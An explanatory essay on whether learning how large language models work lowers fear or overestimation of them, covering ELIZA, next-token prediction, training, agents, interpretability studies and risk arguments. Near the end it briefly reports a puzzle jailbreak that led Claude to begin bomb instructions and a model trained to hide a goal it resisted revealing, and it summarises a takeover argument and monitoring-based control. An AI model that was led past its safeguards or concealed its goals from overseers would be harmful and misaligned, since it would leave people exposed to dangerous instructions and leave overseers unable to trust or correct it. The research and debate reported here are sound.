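# Does Understanding How Large Language Models Work Reduce Fear or Overestimation of Their Intelligence?

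## The claim and the technical background it relies on

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Teachers, journalists and critics of the AI industry often say that people find these systems impressive or frightening because they don't know how LLMs work. On this view, someone who learns that a chatbot predicts the next word from patterns in text will no longer fear it or think it intelligent.

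Understanding how large language models work might reduce fear of them, and it might reduce overestimation of their intelligence, but either claim could be true without the other. Someone might conclude that a chatbot is much less clever than it sounds and then worry more, because her employer has just put it in charge of customer complaints. Someone else might be impressed by what training achieves, yet feel calmer after seeing that engineers build and adjust the system.

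### From ELIZA to the classroom

The best-known early version of this claim comes from the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, in *ELIZA* (1966), the paper that introduced one of the first chatbots. It begins, "It is said that to explain is to explain away," which Weizenbaum thought was especially true of AI. He wrote that a program may dazzle even an experienced observer, but once someone explains its workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and comes to see the program as a curiosity rather than as intelligent.

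The claim is easy to believe in ELIZA's case. The program scanned the user's sentence for keywords, each of which came with templates. For "It seems that you hate me", one template matched any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It split the sentence into those four parts, and a reply rule put the third, "hate", into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program had no representation of what hating is, so a nonsense verb would have worked just as well. When a sentence held no keyword, ELIZA produced a remark like "Please go on" or brought back something the user had typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried when he described the program held about 50 keywords, and a patient person could work out the replies with pencil and paper.

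Weizenbaum was describing a reaction he took to be familiar, not reporting an experiment, and he did not say that explanation removes fear. He worried about credulity. Some of his subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and he saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program creates the illusion of understanding, at a time when people were basing more and more important decisions on computer output. If anything, he wanted explanation to make people warier. He also recalled a case that fits poorly with his own maxim. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, quotes him remembering that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, was among the people drawn into conversation with it.

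In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna say they are attempting what Weizenbaum attempted, which is to teach people how the systems work and "dispel the notion that they are thinking machines". Their publisher's cover copy extends the claim to fear, calling worries that AI will take over the world or replace every worker "all symptoms of the hype". *A.I. Isn't People* (2026), a piece in the newsletter Today in Tabs, offers a modern version of "I could have written that". It rejects the idea that nobody understands LLMs and points out that the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a working one in 200 lines of Python.

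Education policy contains a milder form of the claim. In the executive order *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (White House, 2025), President Trump declared that early exposure to AI concepts "demystifies this powerful technology". The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal told Education Week (2023) that people talk about AI "like a conscious ether that surrounds us", and that students need to see it as something people make and control. Under the OECD and European Commission's *Interactive AILit Framework*, a set of guidelines for schools, pupils pick a myth such as "AI understands like humans" and make a poster or podcast that corrects it "by explaining how AI works". Advanced pupils practise describing AI systems without words that imply human traits. The OECD and European Commission also list "anxiety and misconceptions" among the barriers that AI education has to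 address.

These programmes don't all promise the same result, though. According to the 2025 draft of the framework, quoted in Government Technology's *International Experts Unveil AILit Framework for Education*, demystifying the technology would teach pupils about "both AI's capabilities and limitations". A pupil who had thought chatbots useless could leave that lesson with a higher opinion of them.

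### How an LLM produces text

The phrase "predicts the next word" covers a procedure with several parts. To produce one token, an LLM-based chatbot goes through these steps:

1. Software splits the text so far into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word becomes several. The network can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, its context window.
2. The network replaces each token with a long list of numbers, its embedding. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists.
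3. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Most LLMs use a design from 2017, the transformer. In each layer an operation named attention works out, for every token, how much weight to give each of the tokens before it, and mixes in their information accordingly. In "The dog stayed home because it was tired", this is how the list for "it" can take on information from "dog". A further operation then transforms each token's list separately.
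4. From the final list for the last token, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands of tokens or more.
5. A formula turns the scores into probabilities.
6. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again from the longer text.

Step 5 is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the", and pretend that the vocabulary has only three tokens: "sofa" with a score of 2, "floor" with 1 and "roof" with 0. The formula, known as the softmax function, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

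p(token) = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The three powers are e^2 = 7.39, e^1 = 2.72 and e^0 = 1, and they add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.67 for "sofa", 0.24 for "floor" and 0.09 for "roof". Raising a token's score by one point makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other tokens.

The network outputs those probabilities, and the program then uses a separate rule to pick a token from them. It can always take the most likely token, which here is "sofa", or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which gives "roof" about one time in eleven. Developers can also divide all the scores by a number, called the temperature, before applying the formula. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the example's probabilities to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

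In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) emphasizes the difference between the probabilities a model has learned and the particular text it produces. Lin traces the familiar cautious "assistant voice" partly to low temperatures and long hidden instructions, both of which the company running the chatbot could change. Many people instead think of a chatbot's output as the average of the internet.

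### Where the scores come from

The scores depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, billions of them in a typical LLM. Developers set the weights in stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The network receives existing text and, at each position, gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then computes a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. In the example above, the penalty is 0.41 if the text continues with "sofa", 1.41 if it continues with "floor" and 2.41 if it continues with "roof". The program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

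The network learns whatever lowers the penalty, including grammar and facts about presidents, without anyone writing these in. In ELIZA, by contrast, Weizenbaum or another script writer typed in every rule. Karpathy's 200 lines of code can be read in an afternoon and explain how to train and run a network, but they don't show what a large network's billions of weights have come to encode. People disagree about how this affects Weizenbaum's maxim.

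Pretraining alone produces a base model, which behaves quite unlike a chatbot. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) describes a test of the base version of GPT-2, a small, old model from OpenAI. Given the words "who was the president in 1880", the model didn't name anyone but continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire". The claim is made up, but the continuation is sensible in one respect, since in ordinary prose such a phrase usually leads into more about the person. When told to answer in iambic pentameter, the model treated the instruction as more text to continue.

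Developers then turn the model into a chatbot by post-training. They train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They also have people rate or compare its responses, and adjust the weights so that the highly rated kinds become more probable (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Finally, they have the model attempt tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin warns against picturing it as a filter on top of an unchanged core. The finished chatbot still goes through the six steps above for every token, but with very different probabilities.

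The weights stay fixed after training, so a conversation doesn't change them. However, a product may save notes about a user and add them to the context of later conversations.

### Models as agents

Companies also connect models to tools. The surrounding software treats some of the model's output as commands, such as searching a database, opening a file or running a program. The software carries out each command and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to produce its next tokens. People call a system that works in this loop an agent.

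The columnist for The Argument used an agent, Claude Code, to modify a video game. When the game crashed, the columnist told the agent when it had happened and that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop. The agent found the right file, read the message and changed the code, and the game then ran. Each call to the model in a loop like this is still next-token prediction, as Lin notes, but the loop as a whole can work as a decision-making controller.

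A lesson on how LLMs work might include all of this or stop at pretraining, so two people who truthfully say they have learned the mechanism may have learned rather different things. In a 2025 article for The Atlantic, Tyler Austin Harper complained that people fail to grasp how LLMs work, and described the models' writing as a series of "statistically informed guesses" about the next word. The Argument's columnist replies that this roughly fits a base model but misleads readers about the finished product. Lin sees the same mistake in the slogan "just autocomplete", which describes the whole deployed system by the task the model was first trained on. He is equally critical of slogans that present LLMs as budding minds.

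### Five outcomes

Researchers who study whether such lessons change people's minds have measured several different things, which people often group together as "hype" or "fear". At least five of these things need separate names.

| Outcome | Meaning | A question or test that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability estimate | A person's judgment of which tasks an AI system can do and how well | "How many of these 20 legal questions will the chatbot get right?" |
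| Mind attribution | Believing that a system has mental capacities such as intentions, beliefs or feelings | "Can the chatbot feel hurt?" |
| Fear of AI | Worry about harm from AI, to oneself, to society or to humanity | "How worried are you that AI will cost you your job?" |
| Reliance | How far a person accepts a system's answers, right or wrong | Show people a wrong answer and count how many adopt it |
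| Receptivity | Willingness to use AI, or to have it do a task in place of a person | "Would you let AI prepare your tax return?" |

Capability and mind are probably the easiest pair to confuse, because "intelligent" can mean either. Psychologists divide mind attribution into two kinds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that people may credit an entity with agency (planning, self-control, communication) or with experience (pain, pleasure, consciousness), and that crediting it with competence does not commit anyone to thinking that it feels. Suppose a user who believes that a chatbot is a lonely, person-like thing that can only chat learns about post-training and tool loops. She may well attribute less of a mind to it while rating its capabilities higher, and if she works as a programmer, her fear may also increase.

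Fear can also shift from one harm to another. Bender and Hanna dismiss estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity as fantasy, but in the same few pages they try to alarm readers about other harms. They describe how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in January 2020, after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his driver's licence photo to a frame of surveillance video. They also describe apps that teenagers use to make fake nude images of classmates. A reader persuaded by their book would tell pollsters she was less worried about AI or more worried, depending on which harm they asked about.

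Understanding how a language model works can reduce a person's over-reliance on it while increasing their receptivity to it. In 2023, as Bender and Hanna recount, the lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a brief in a suit against an airline, citing precedents he had got from ChatGPT. The other side's lawyers could not find some of them, and the court fined him. A lawyer who knows that a model without a search tool generates a citation token by token, like any other text, has a good reason to check every one. Knowing where the risk lies, she may also feel freer to use the chatbot for first drafts.

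### What "overestimation" needs

The obvious way to tell whether someone overestimates a system's capability is to compare their estimate with its performance on a stated task. Suppose a person expects a chatbot to get 90 of 100 questions right and it gets 70. He overestimates it by 20. If a lesson on next-token prediction lowers his guess to 50, he underestimates it by 20, so his calibration, the match between what he expects and how the system performs, has not improved. If a study reports only that the lesson lowered people's estimates, readers cannot tell whether those estimates became more accurate.

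What counts as overestimating LLMs also changes as they improve. Anyone who formed an opinion of them from the GPT-2 base model and kept it would now greatly underestimate them.

Judging AI systems by how human-like they are can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same system. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* acknowledges that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but maintains that seeming to understand language is not the same as understanding it the way humans do. Someone who expects medal-level performance and a human-like inner life would be right about the performance but, by that argument, unjustified about the inner life. There is no agreed test for feelings or consciousness, so a researcher can measure whether people attribute less of a mind to AI but has a much harder time showing that their views became more accurate.

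Excessive fear is even harder to identify than overestimation. At a US Senate forum in late 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked attendees for their probability that AI would bring doom, and Bender and Hanna report answers from 0 to 90 percent. Because informed people disagree that widely, there is no standard figure for judging whether someone's fear of catastrophe is excessive. Fear of more ordinary harms, such as a wrongful arrest or a lost job, is easier to check against records.

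Reliance can be measured by checking a user's decisions against the correct answers, but the measure has to count both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 95 percent of each. She accepts 19 wrong answers and rejects 4 right ones, making 23 mistakes. A lesson then makes her more suspicious of every answer, and she accepts only 70 percent of each. She now accepts 14 wrong answers but rejects 24 right ones, making 38 mistakes. The lesson has reduced her over-reliance but made her decisions worse. To do better, she would have to learn which answers to doubt.

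### Tested and self-rated knowledge

Testing the claim also requires a measure of how well people understand how AI works. Researchers usually discuss this understanding as AI literacy. The OECD, in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, defines AI literacy as the knowledge, skills and attitudes with which learners understand how AI systems work, judge their outputs and use them ethically and creatively. This covers much more than knowing how the systems work. Someone can write excellent prompts without knowing what a token is, and someone who can derive the softmax function may still be bad at spotting wrong answers. The definition also includes attitudes, so a study that used it to test whether literacy changes attitudes would count attitudes as part of both the cause and the effect.

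Researchers measure tested literacy by counting right answers and self-rated literacy by asking people about their own knowledge. The OECD's international school assessment, PISA, will include media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI* reports that 89 percent of students in its school programme say they better understand what AI and machine learning are. This self-rating may reflect real learning, confidence, or politeness towards the people who ran the course.

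How a study measures knowledge matters a great deal for the claim about fear. Someone who likes AI and uses it daily may rate her knowledge highly because she is comfortable with it, whether or not she can explain pretraining. In a survey that relies on self-ratings, people like her will make knowledge appear to reduce fear, even if their comfort with the technology explains both their high ratings and their low fear. A test of factual knowledge is less prone to this problem, though enthusiasts may also learn more. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to a lesson can separate the effect of knowledge from the traits of people who seek it out.

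## What follows from the mechanism about intelligence and danger

Surveys and experiments can measure whether people think less of chatbots after learning how they work, but not whether they should. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about the second question before ChatGPT existed. The usual argument for thinking less of them is that an LLM only predicts the next word, so it can't understand anything, solve hard problems or pose much of a threat. People mean different things by this, and some versions of the argument are much better than others.

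### Form without meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller gave the argument its most exact form. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intents people use them to convey, represented as a set of pairs (e, i). For example, e might be the sentence "Open the window!" and i the speaker's wish to have a particular window opened. Understanding a sentence means getting from e to i. A model trained only to predict text receives the e's and never the i's, so it can't learn the relation. More text would not help, because it would only add more e's.

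Bender and Koller's best-known illustration involves an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, and one day cuts B off and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is but gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to tell her. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, one of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

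In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to meaning. They explained that the output seems meaningful to users because people understand one another by guessing what the speaker knows and wants, and they do the same with any text in a language they know. When a model's output seems coherent, the reader has supplied much of the coherence. Anyone who accepts this has a good reason to stop treating fluency as a sign of understanding, even if they reject the rest of the argument.

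In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) examined the word "know". Suppose a chatbot, asked which country lies south of Rwanda, answers "Burundi". On Shanahan's account, the underlying model has computed which words are likely to follow the question, given the statistics of human text. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word differs from knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, a model that continues "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little" doesn't thereby know a fact, because "twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state one. Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge, but only in the way an encyclopedia does.

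In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan argued that the word "belief" fits some LLM-based systems better than others. Many readers had taken him to mean that LLMs are only next-token predictors and so could never have beliefs, but he rejected that reading and regretted some of his own sentences. The word fits a simple chatbot badly, because the chatbot can't go and look when someone asks whether a pot is full of water. It fits a system that can take in images, fetch web pages or run code better, and one with a camera and a body better still. It therefore fits the coding agent that read a screenshot to find out why a game had crashed better than it fits a simple chatbot.

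Bender and Koller's argument has two parts, which support different conclusions about how much to lower an estimate of a model's intelligence. One is a claim about understanding, which depends on their definition of meaning. Some philosophers define meaning differently. On one family of theories, which Freire and colleagues review, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words and the inferences it supports. For example, calling something a dog implies that it is an animal. A model could learn a good deal of this kind of meaning from text.

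The other part is a prediction that a system without meaning will eventually fail where meaning matters, as the octopus does with the bear. Bender and Koller consider the possibility that models trained only on separate texts in two languages might one day translate as accurately as models trained on matched translations. If that happened, they say, it would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. On that reading, no score on a translation test could count against their view of understanding, but their view also gives no reason to expect a low score. A reader persuaded by the definition should attribute less of a mind to chatbots, but she should lower her estimate of their capabilities only if the prediction also holds up.

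### Consciousness and the architecture

A more direct argument from mechanism to mind concerns consciousness. In 2022 Google's chatbot model LaMDA became famous when one of the company's engineers suggested that it was sentient. Shardlow and Przybyła (2024), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, reply that no transformer can be conscious. They rely on Integrated Information Theory, on which a system is conscious only if its parts affect one another so densely that nobody could divide it into modules without losing most of what it does. They give three reasons why LLMs fail this test:

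- **Weak links between steps.** Each run of the network passes only one word to the next run. In LaMDA a list of 8,192 numbers represents that word, while the network has 137 billion weights, or about 17 million times as many. Two people who exchange words don't form a joint consciousness, and Shardlow and Przybyła see the runs of an LLM in the same way.
- **No loops within a step.** Within a single run, information flows from the first layer to the last and never back. The input fully determines the first layer, so it can't belong to a conscious whole. Remove it, and the same reasoning applies to the second layer, and so on until nothing remains.
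- **Modular hardware.** Ordinary computers simulate the network on chips built from loosely connected modules. According to the theory, a simulation doesn't inherit the consciousness of what it simulates.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because more than one word connects the steps. Attention lets the network use the internal numbers it computed for earlier tokens, and most software stores those numbers between steps. The third reason would apply equally to a perfect computer simulation of a human brain, which could presumably do everything the brain's owner can do, so it can't be used to judge how capable an AI system is.

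All three also depend on a disputed theory. Freire and colleagues point out that no theory of consciousness is generally accepted. Functionalist theories, which hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, leave more room for conscious machines. The philosopher David Chalmers takes that possibility seriously, but he has also listed the lack of loops among the obstacles to consciousness in current LLMs. Architecture is therefore evidence about consciousness, but how much weight it deserves depends on which theory is right.

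Even without such a theory, knowing about training does justify discounting a model's claims about its feelings, because a model trained on human writing would make such claims whether or not it had feelings. Shardlow and Przybyła note that LaMDA would also speak as Mount Everest when prompted to, and that the famous conversation included a question that assumed it was sentient. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) says that contemporary LLMs are "surely more than" stochastic parrots and that there is little reason to take their claims of consciousness seriously, two judgments that the word "only" tends to run together.

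### What it can take to predict a token

The main reply to the "only" argument is that a training task doesn't determine what a network learns in order to perform it. Suppose, for example, that the text so far is "4,817 × 2,963 =" and, for simplicity, that every digit is one token. The correct continuation is 14,272,771. Rounding to 4,800 × 3,000 gives 14,400,000, which gets only the first two digits right. The last digit is also easy, since it depends only on 7 × 3 = 21. The five digits in between depend on carrying, and there is no easy way to guess them.

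A network that could only guess those five digits would give each correct one a probability of about 0.1, so its training penalty would be −ln(0.1) = 2.30 per digit, or 11.5 for all five. A network that could multiply would have a penalty near zero. Memorizing products is a poor substitute for multiplying, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and about 8 quadrillion pairs of eight-digit ones. A system that reliably gets new pairs right must therefore have some way to multiply, whether inside the network, by writing out the working as text, or by calling a calculator.

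Training may not produce a network that can multiply. It may instead produce one that writes plausible but wrong digits, as many LLMs have done with long multiplications. "Next-token prediction" describes both networks equally well, so telling them apart requires testing.

Researchers can sometimes look inside a model as well. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the network combines them to get 95, a method nobody programmed. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition in the text it learned from. So a user can't find out how a chatbot works just by asking it.

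Predicting one word can require anticipating a later one. In a LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gives a smaller example, the question "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" To begin the answer with "An" rather than "A", the model must already have chosen "astronomer".

Games offer a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly what there is to represent. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-like network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its moves changed. The second finding matters more because, as Freire and colleagues warn, researchers can often read information out of a network that the network never uses. Altering the representation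 is a way to check whether the network uses it. They add that tracking a board, or the world, in this way falls short of human understanding, which also involves acting in the world and talking with others about what is true.

### One system, several descriptions

Both sides can agree on every fact about the mechanism and still disagree about what to call it. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any information-processing system: what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. A cash register, for example, adds prices by adding digits and carrying, and it does this with gears or circuits. Someone who says it is "just gears" has answered only the third question.

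The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly argued that someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves better by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by calculating what its circuits will do. He called this the intentional stance. Adopting it doesn't establish whether the program has an inner life. LLM users have the same practical reason to talk about what a model "thinks", as long as they remember that they are doing so to predict its behavior.

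Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the corresponding mistake the redescription fallacy. A critic commits it by arguing that a system can't have some cognitive capacity because its operations are merely statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token predictions. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is just hammers hitting strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is just neurons firing. They accept an argument from mechanism if it comes with evidence that a system of that kind can't carry out the process in question.

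Some arguments meet that standard. A network with 100 layers has 100 rounds of processing for each token, so it can't complete a calculation that needs thousands of successive steps without writing down intermediate results and continuing from them. This is one reason models do better when they write out their reasoning. ELIZA is an even clearer case because anyone who had read its script knew everything it could do. By contrast, knowing how developers train an LLM isn't enough to know what the resulting weights do.

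### Planning a rhyme

The most widely reported evidence about what the weights do comes from a rhyming couplet in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team at Anthropic expected to find that the model improvised, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

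To find out, the researchers built a replacement model that imitates the original using "features", internal signals that often correspond to a concept people can recognise. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break in the original model, it wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". The same intervention at other positions in the poem had no effect.

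This is good evidence that the model planned this rhyme, but weaker evidence about LLMs in general. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as existence proofs. Anthropic also sells the model it studied, so replications by others on other models are useful. Several appeared in 2026. They tested whether a model represents the rhyme in advance and, separately, whether it chooses the words in between to lead up to it.

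| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *What's the plan?* (2026) | 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights | Evidence of planning across the range |
| Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion | Larger models represent the rhyme in advance but don't write towards it |
| *Where's the Plan?* (2026) | Qwen, Gemma and Llama models | In the Qwen and Llama families, a clear signal at the line break only in the largest model |
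| *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) | Small open models, up to 2.6 billion | No planning found; the models choose the rhyme when they reach it |

Hanna and Ameisen steered a model towards a new rhyme, kept the words it wrote on the way, and then let it finish the line without steering. The model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time, so those words can't have been leading strongly towards the new one. The negative result in *Planning or Improvisation?* comes from a thorough test of 8,640 generated lines, but the paper's tools might have missed a plan stored in a less recognisable form. The result also conflicts with *What's the plan?* on small models. The studies mostly agree that something like advance planning appears as models get larger, even if it is less complete than what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

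Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported the original finding as contrary to the view that AI models are sophisticated autocomplete. That view is right that the model outputs one token at a time. But the small models that improvise and the large ones that plan are all next-token predictors with much the same design, so that description gives no reason to expect one behavior rather than the other.

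### When the target changes

Bender and Koller's argument covers models trained only to predict strings. They say it doesn't extend to models trained on tasks that supply information beyond form. They even grant that a collection of computer code might teach a suitably equipped learner something about meaning, because it contains tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. Post-training supplies information beyond form on a large scale, so today's chatbots fall at least partly outside the original argument.

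Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, think post-training changes what an LLM is. They compare LLMs to Play-Doh, which was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, turning it into a toy. Developers have similarly adjusted LLMs to answer questions and give advice. WD-40, by contrast, is still a water displacer on their view, no matter how many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker never reformulated it for that purpose.

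That may be right about function, but function is a poor guide to capability. A company can optimise a product for giving medical advice and still end up with one that gives bad advice. Their other argument is more useful here. If one model were trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking tips, both would predict tokens, but only the first could answer a question about who pitched a no-hitter in the 1970s. "It predicts the next token" doesn't explain that difference.

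The same goes for the software around a model. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected an existing model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who fully understood the underlying model but didn't know about the tools would have predicted far too low a score.

### Predictions about what LLMs could never do

Some predictions based on arguments from mechanism are now old enough to check. In 2020 Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of its five attempts gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They were plainly right to conclude that the problem was beyond GPT-2, but they also argued that it was beyond "any pure LM".

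AI systems have since done far harder mathematics. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, both formulas have n! terms, or about 2.4 billion billion for a 20-by-20 table. A well-known shortcut computes the determinant in a modest number of steps, but the proofs rule out any such shortcut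 for the permanent over ordinary numbers, because the number of additions and multiplications needed outgrows every fixed power of n. A day later, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), and Gil Kalai, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (November 2026), describe that result, which also passed Lean.

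Results like these are a harder test than a conversation. Both problems were open, so the models had no finished solution to copy. Bender, Gebru and colleagues' point about readers supplying the coherence also doesn't apply, because Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones.

These proofs refute the popular claim that a system which produces text by predicting tokens can't solve hard and genuinely new problems. Bender and Koller's original claim was narrower. It concerned pure language models, and a defender can fairly answer that no pure language model produced these proofs, given how much post-training today's systems receive. But a claim limited to pure models is irrelevant to the chatbots people use. Shanahan never made the broader claim. He wrote in 2022 that a good enough model can do many tasks that demand intelligence in humans by predicting the next token, and he called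 this surprising.

So learning the mechanism gives a person little reason to lower her estimate of the model's capabilities in general, but it can help her judge particular cases. Anthropic reports that Claude declines to answer by default, and that a signal for familiar names switches this default off. The signal sometimes fires for a name the model recognises but has no other information about, and the model then gives a made-up answer. A user who knows this would be most suspicious of confident details about people who are only somewhat well known, which is better than being slightly more suspicious of everything.

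### From mechanism to danger

How much harm an AI system can do depends on what its outputs can bring about and who acts on them. If software runs the commands that a model writes, for example, a predicted token can delete a file. Grzankowski and colleagues remark that if AI systems really were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why they might pose an existential threat. Many people seem to find this thought comforting, but the inference is weak because it leaves out how the outputs are used.

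Consciousness matters even less to how dangerous something is. A virus can kill millions of people without feeling anything. A mouse presumably feels a good deal, but it threatens hardly anyone. A person who stops believing that chatbots have feelings or resentments can reasonably drop any fear that depended on that belief, such as the fear that a chatbot hates her, but this gives her no reason to drop her other worries.

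Some worries grow out of the deflationary view. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that language models are risky because people read meaning and accountability into text that has neither. They describe how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Facebook post saying "good morning" into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. They also warn that extremists could use a model to fill message boards with fake sympathisers and so recruit real people. A reader who learned from this paper to see LLMs as stochastic parrots would also learn several new reasons to worry about them.

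Other arguments start from the fact that developers train LLMs rather than write them line by line. Anthropic says that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told *60 Minutes* in 2023 that designing the learning algorithm was a bit like designing the principle of evolution, and that nobody fully understands the resulting networks. Hinton also worries that, because the weights are plain numbers, developers can run thousands of identical copies, let each learn from different data and then merge what they learned, which human brains can't do.

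Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), take this line of thought furthest. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training adjusts the weights until the model behaves well on the training tasks. It doesn't write any particular goal into the model.
2. Many different internal goals could produce the same good behaviour during training.
3. In new situations those goals can come apart. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners without calories.
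4. An AI far more capable than humans, pursuing goals that its developers never intended, would take resources that people need to survive, and nobody would be able to stop it.

The first two steps follow from how training works, and a person who learns about it should accept them. The third is a claim about what can happen, and evidence from actual models is needed to show how often it does. In a modest example from Anthropic's work, researchers used a puzzle to trick Claude into spelling out "BOMB", and it began to give instructions. It refused only after finishing its sentence, because features that promote grammatical continuity kept it going, though no engineer had written a rule putting grammar ahead of safety. The fourth step needs premises about how capable AI will become, what it will control, and whether people will notice the problem in time. Learning about tokens and weights can't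 establish those premises, though readers may find them plausible for other reasons.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reach a much calmer conclusion, though they don't claim that AI is harmless. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions adapted. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to affect its surroundings, and argue that organisations can limit that power through access restrictions, monitoring and audits. Most of their case concerns how businesses and governments adopt new tools, and little of it depends on how LLMs produce text.

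The mechanism is reassuring on one point. As Shanahan says, a bare LLM does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. It can't send an email unless the surrounding software carries out the command, so whoever runs that software can decide which commands to allow. Not understanding a model therefore doesn't make it impossible to control, just as brewers managed yeast for thousands of years without knowing what it was. But this is only as reassuring as the restrictions are good, and people have a reason to loosen them, because an agent is more useful the more it can do without asking. Opacity also rules out the most straightforward safety check, reading the program to see what it will do. Anthropic's researchers tried other checks on a version of Claude deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal, which it was reluctant to reveal when asked. Their tools found traces of the goal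 inside the network, though the researchers had the advantage of working at the company that built it.

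## What the public believes about how chatbots work and what they can do

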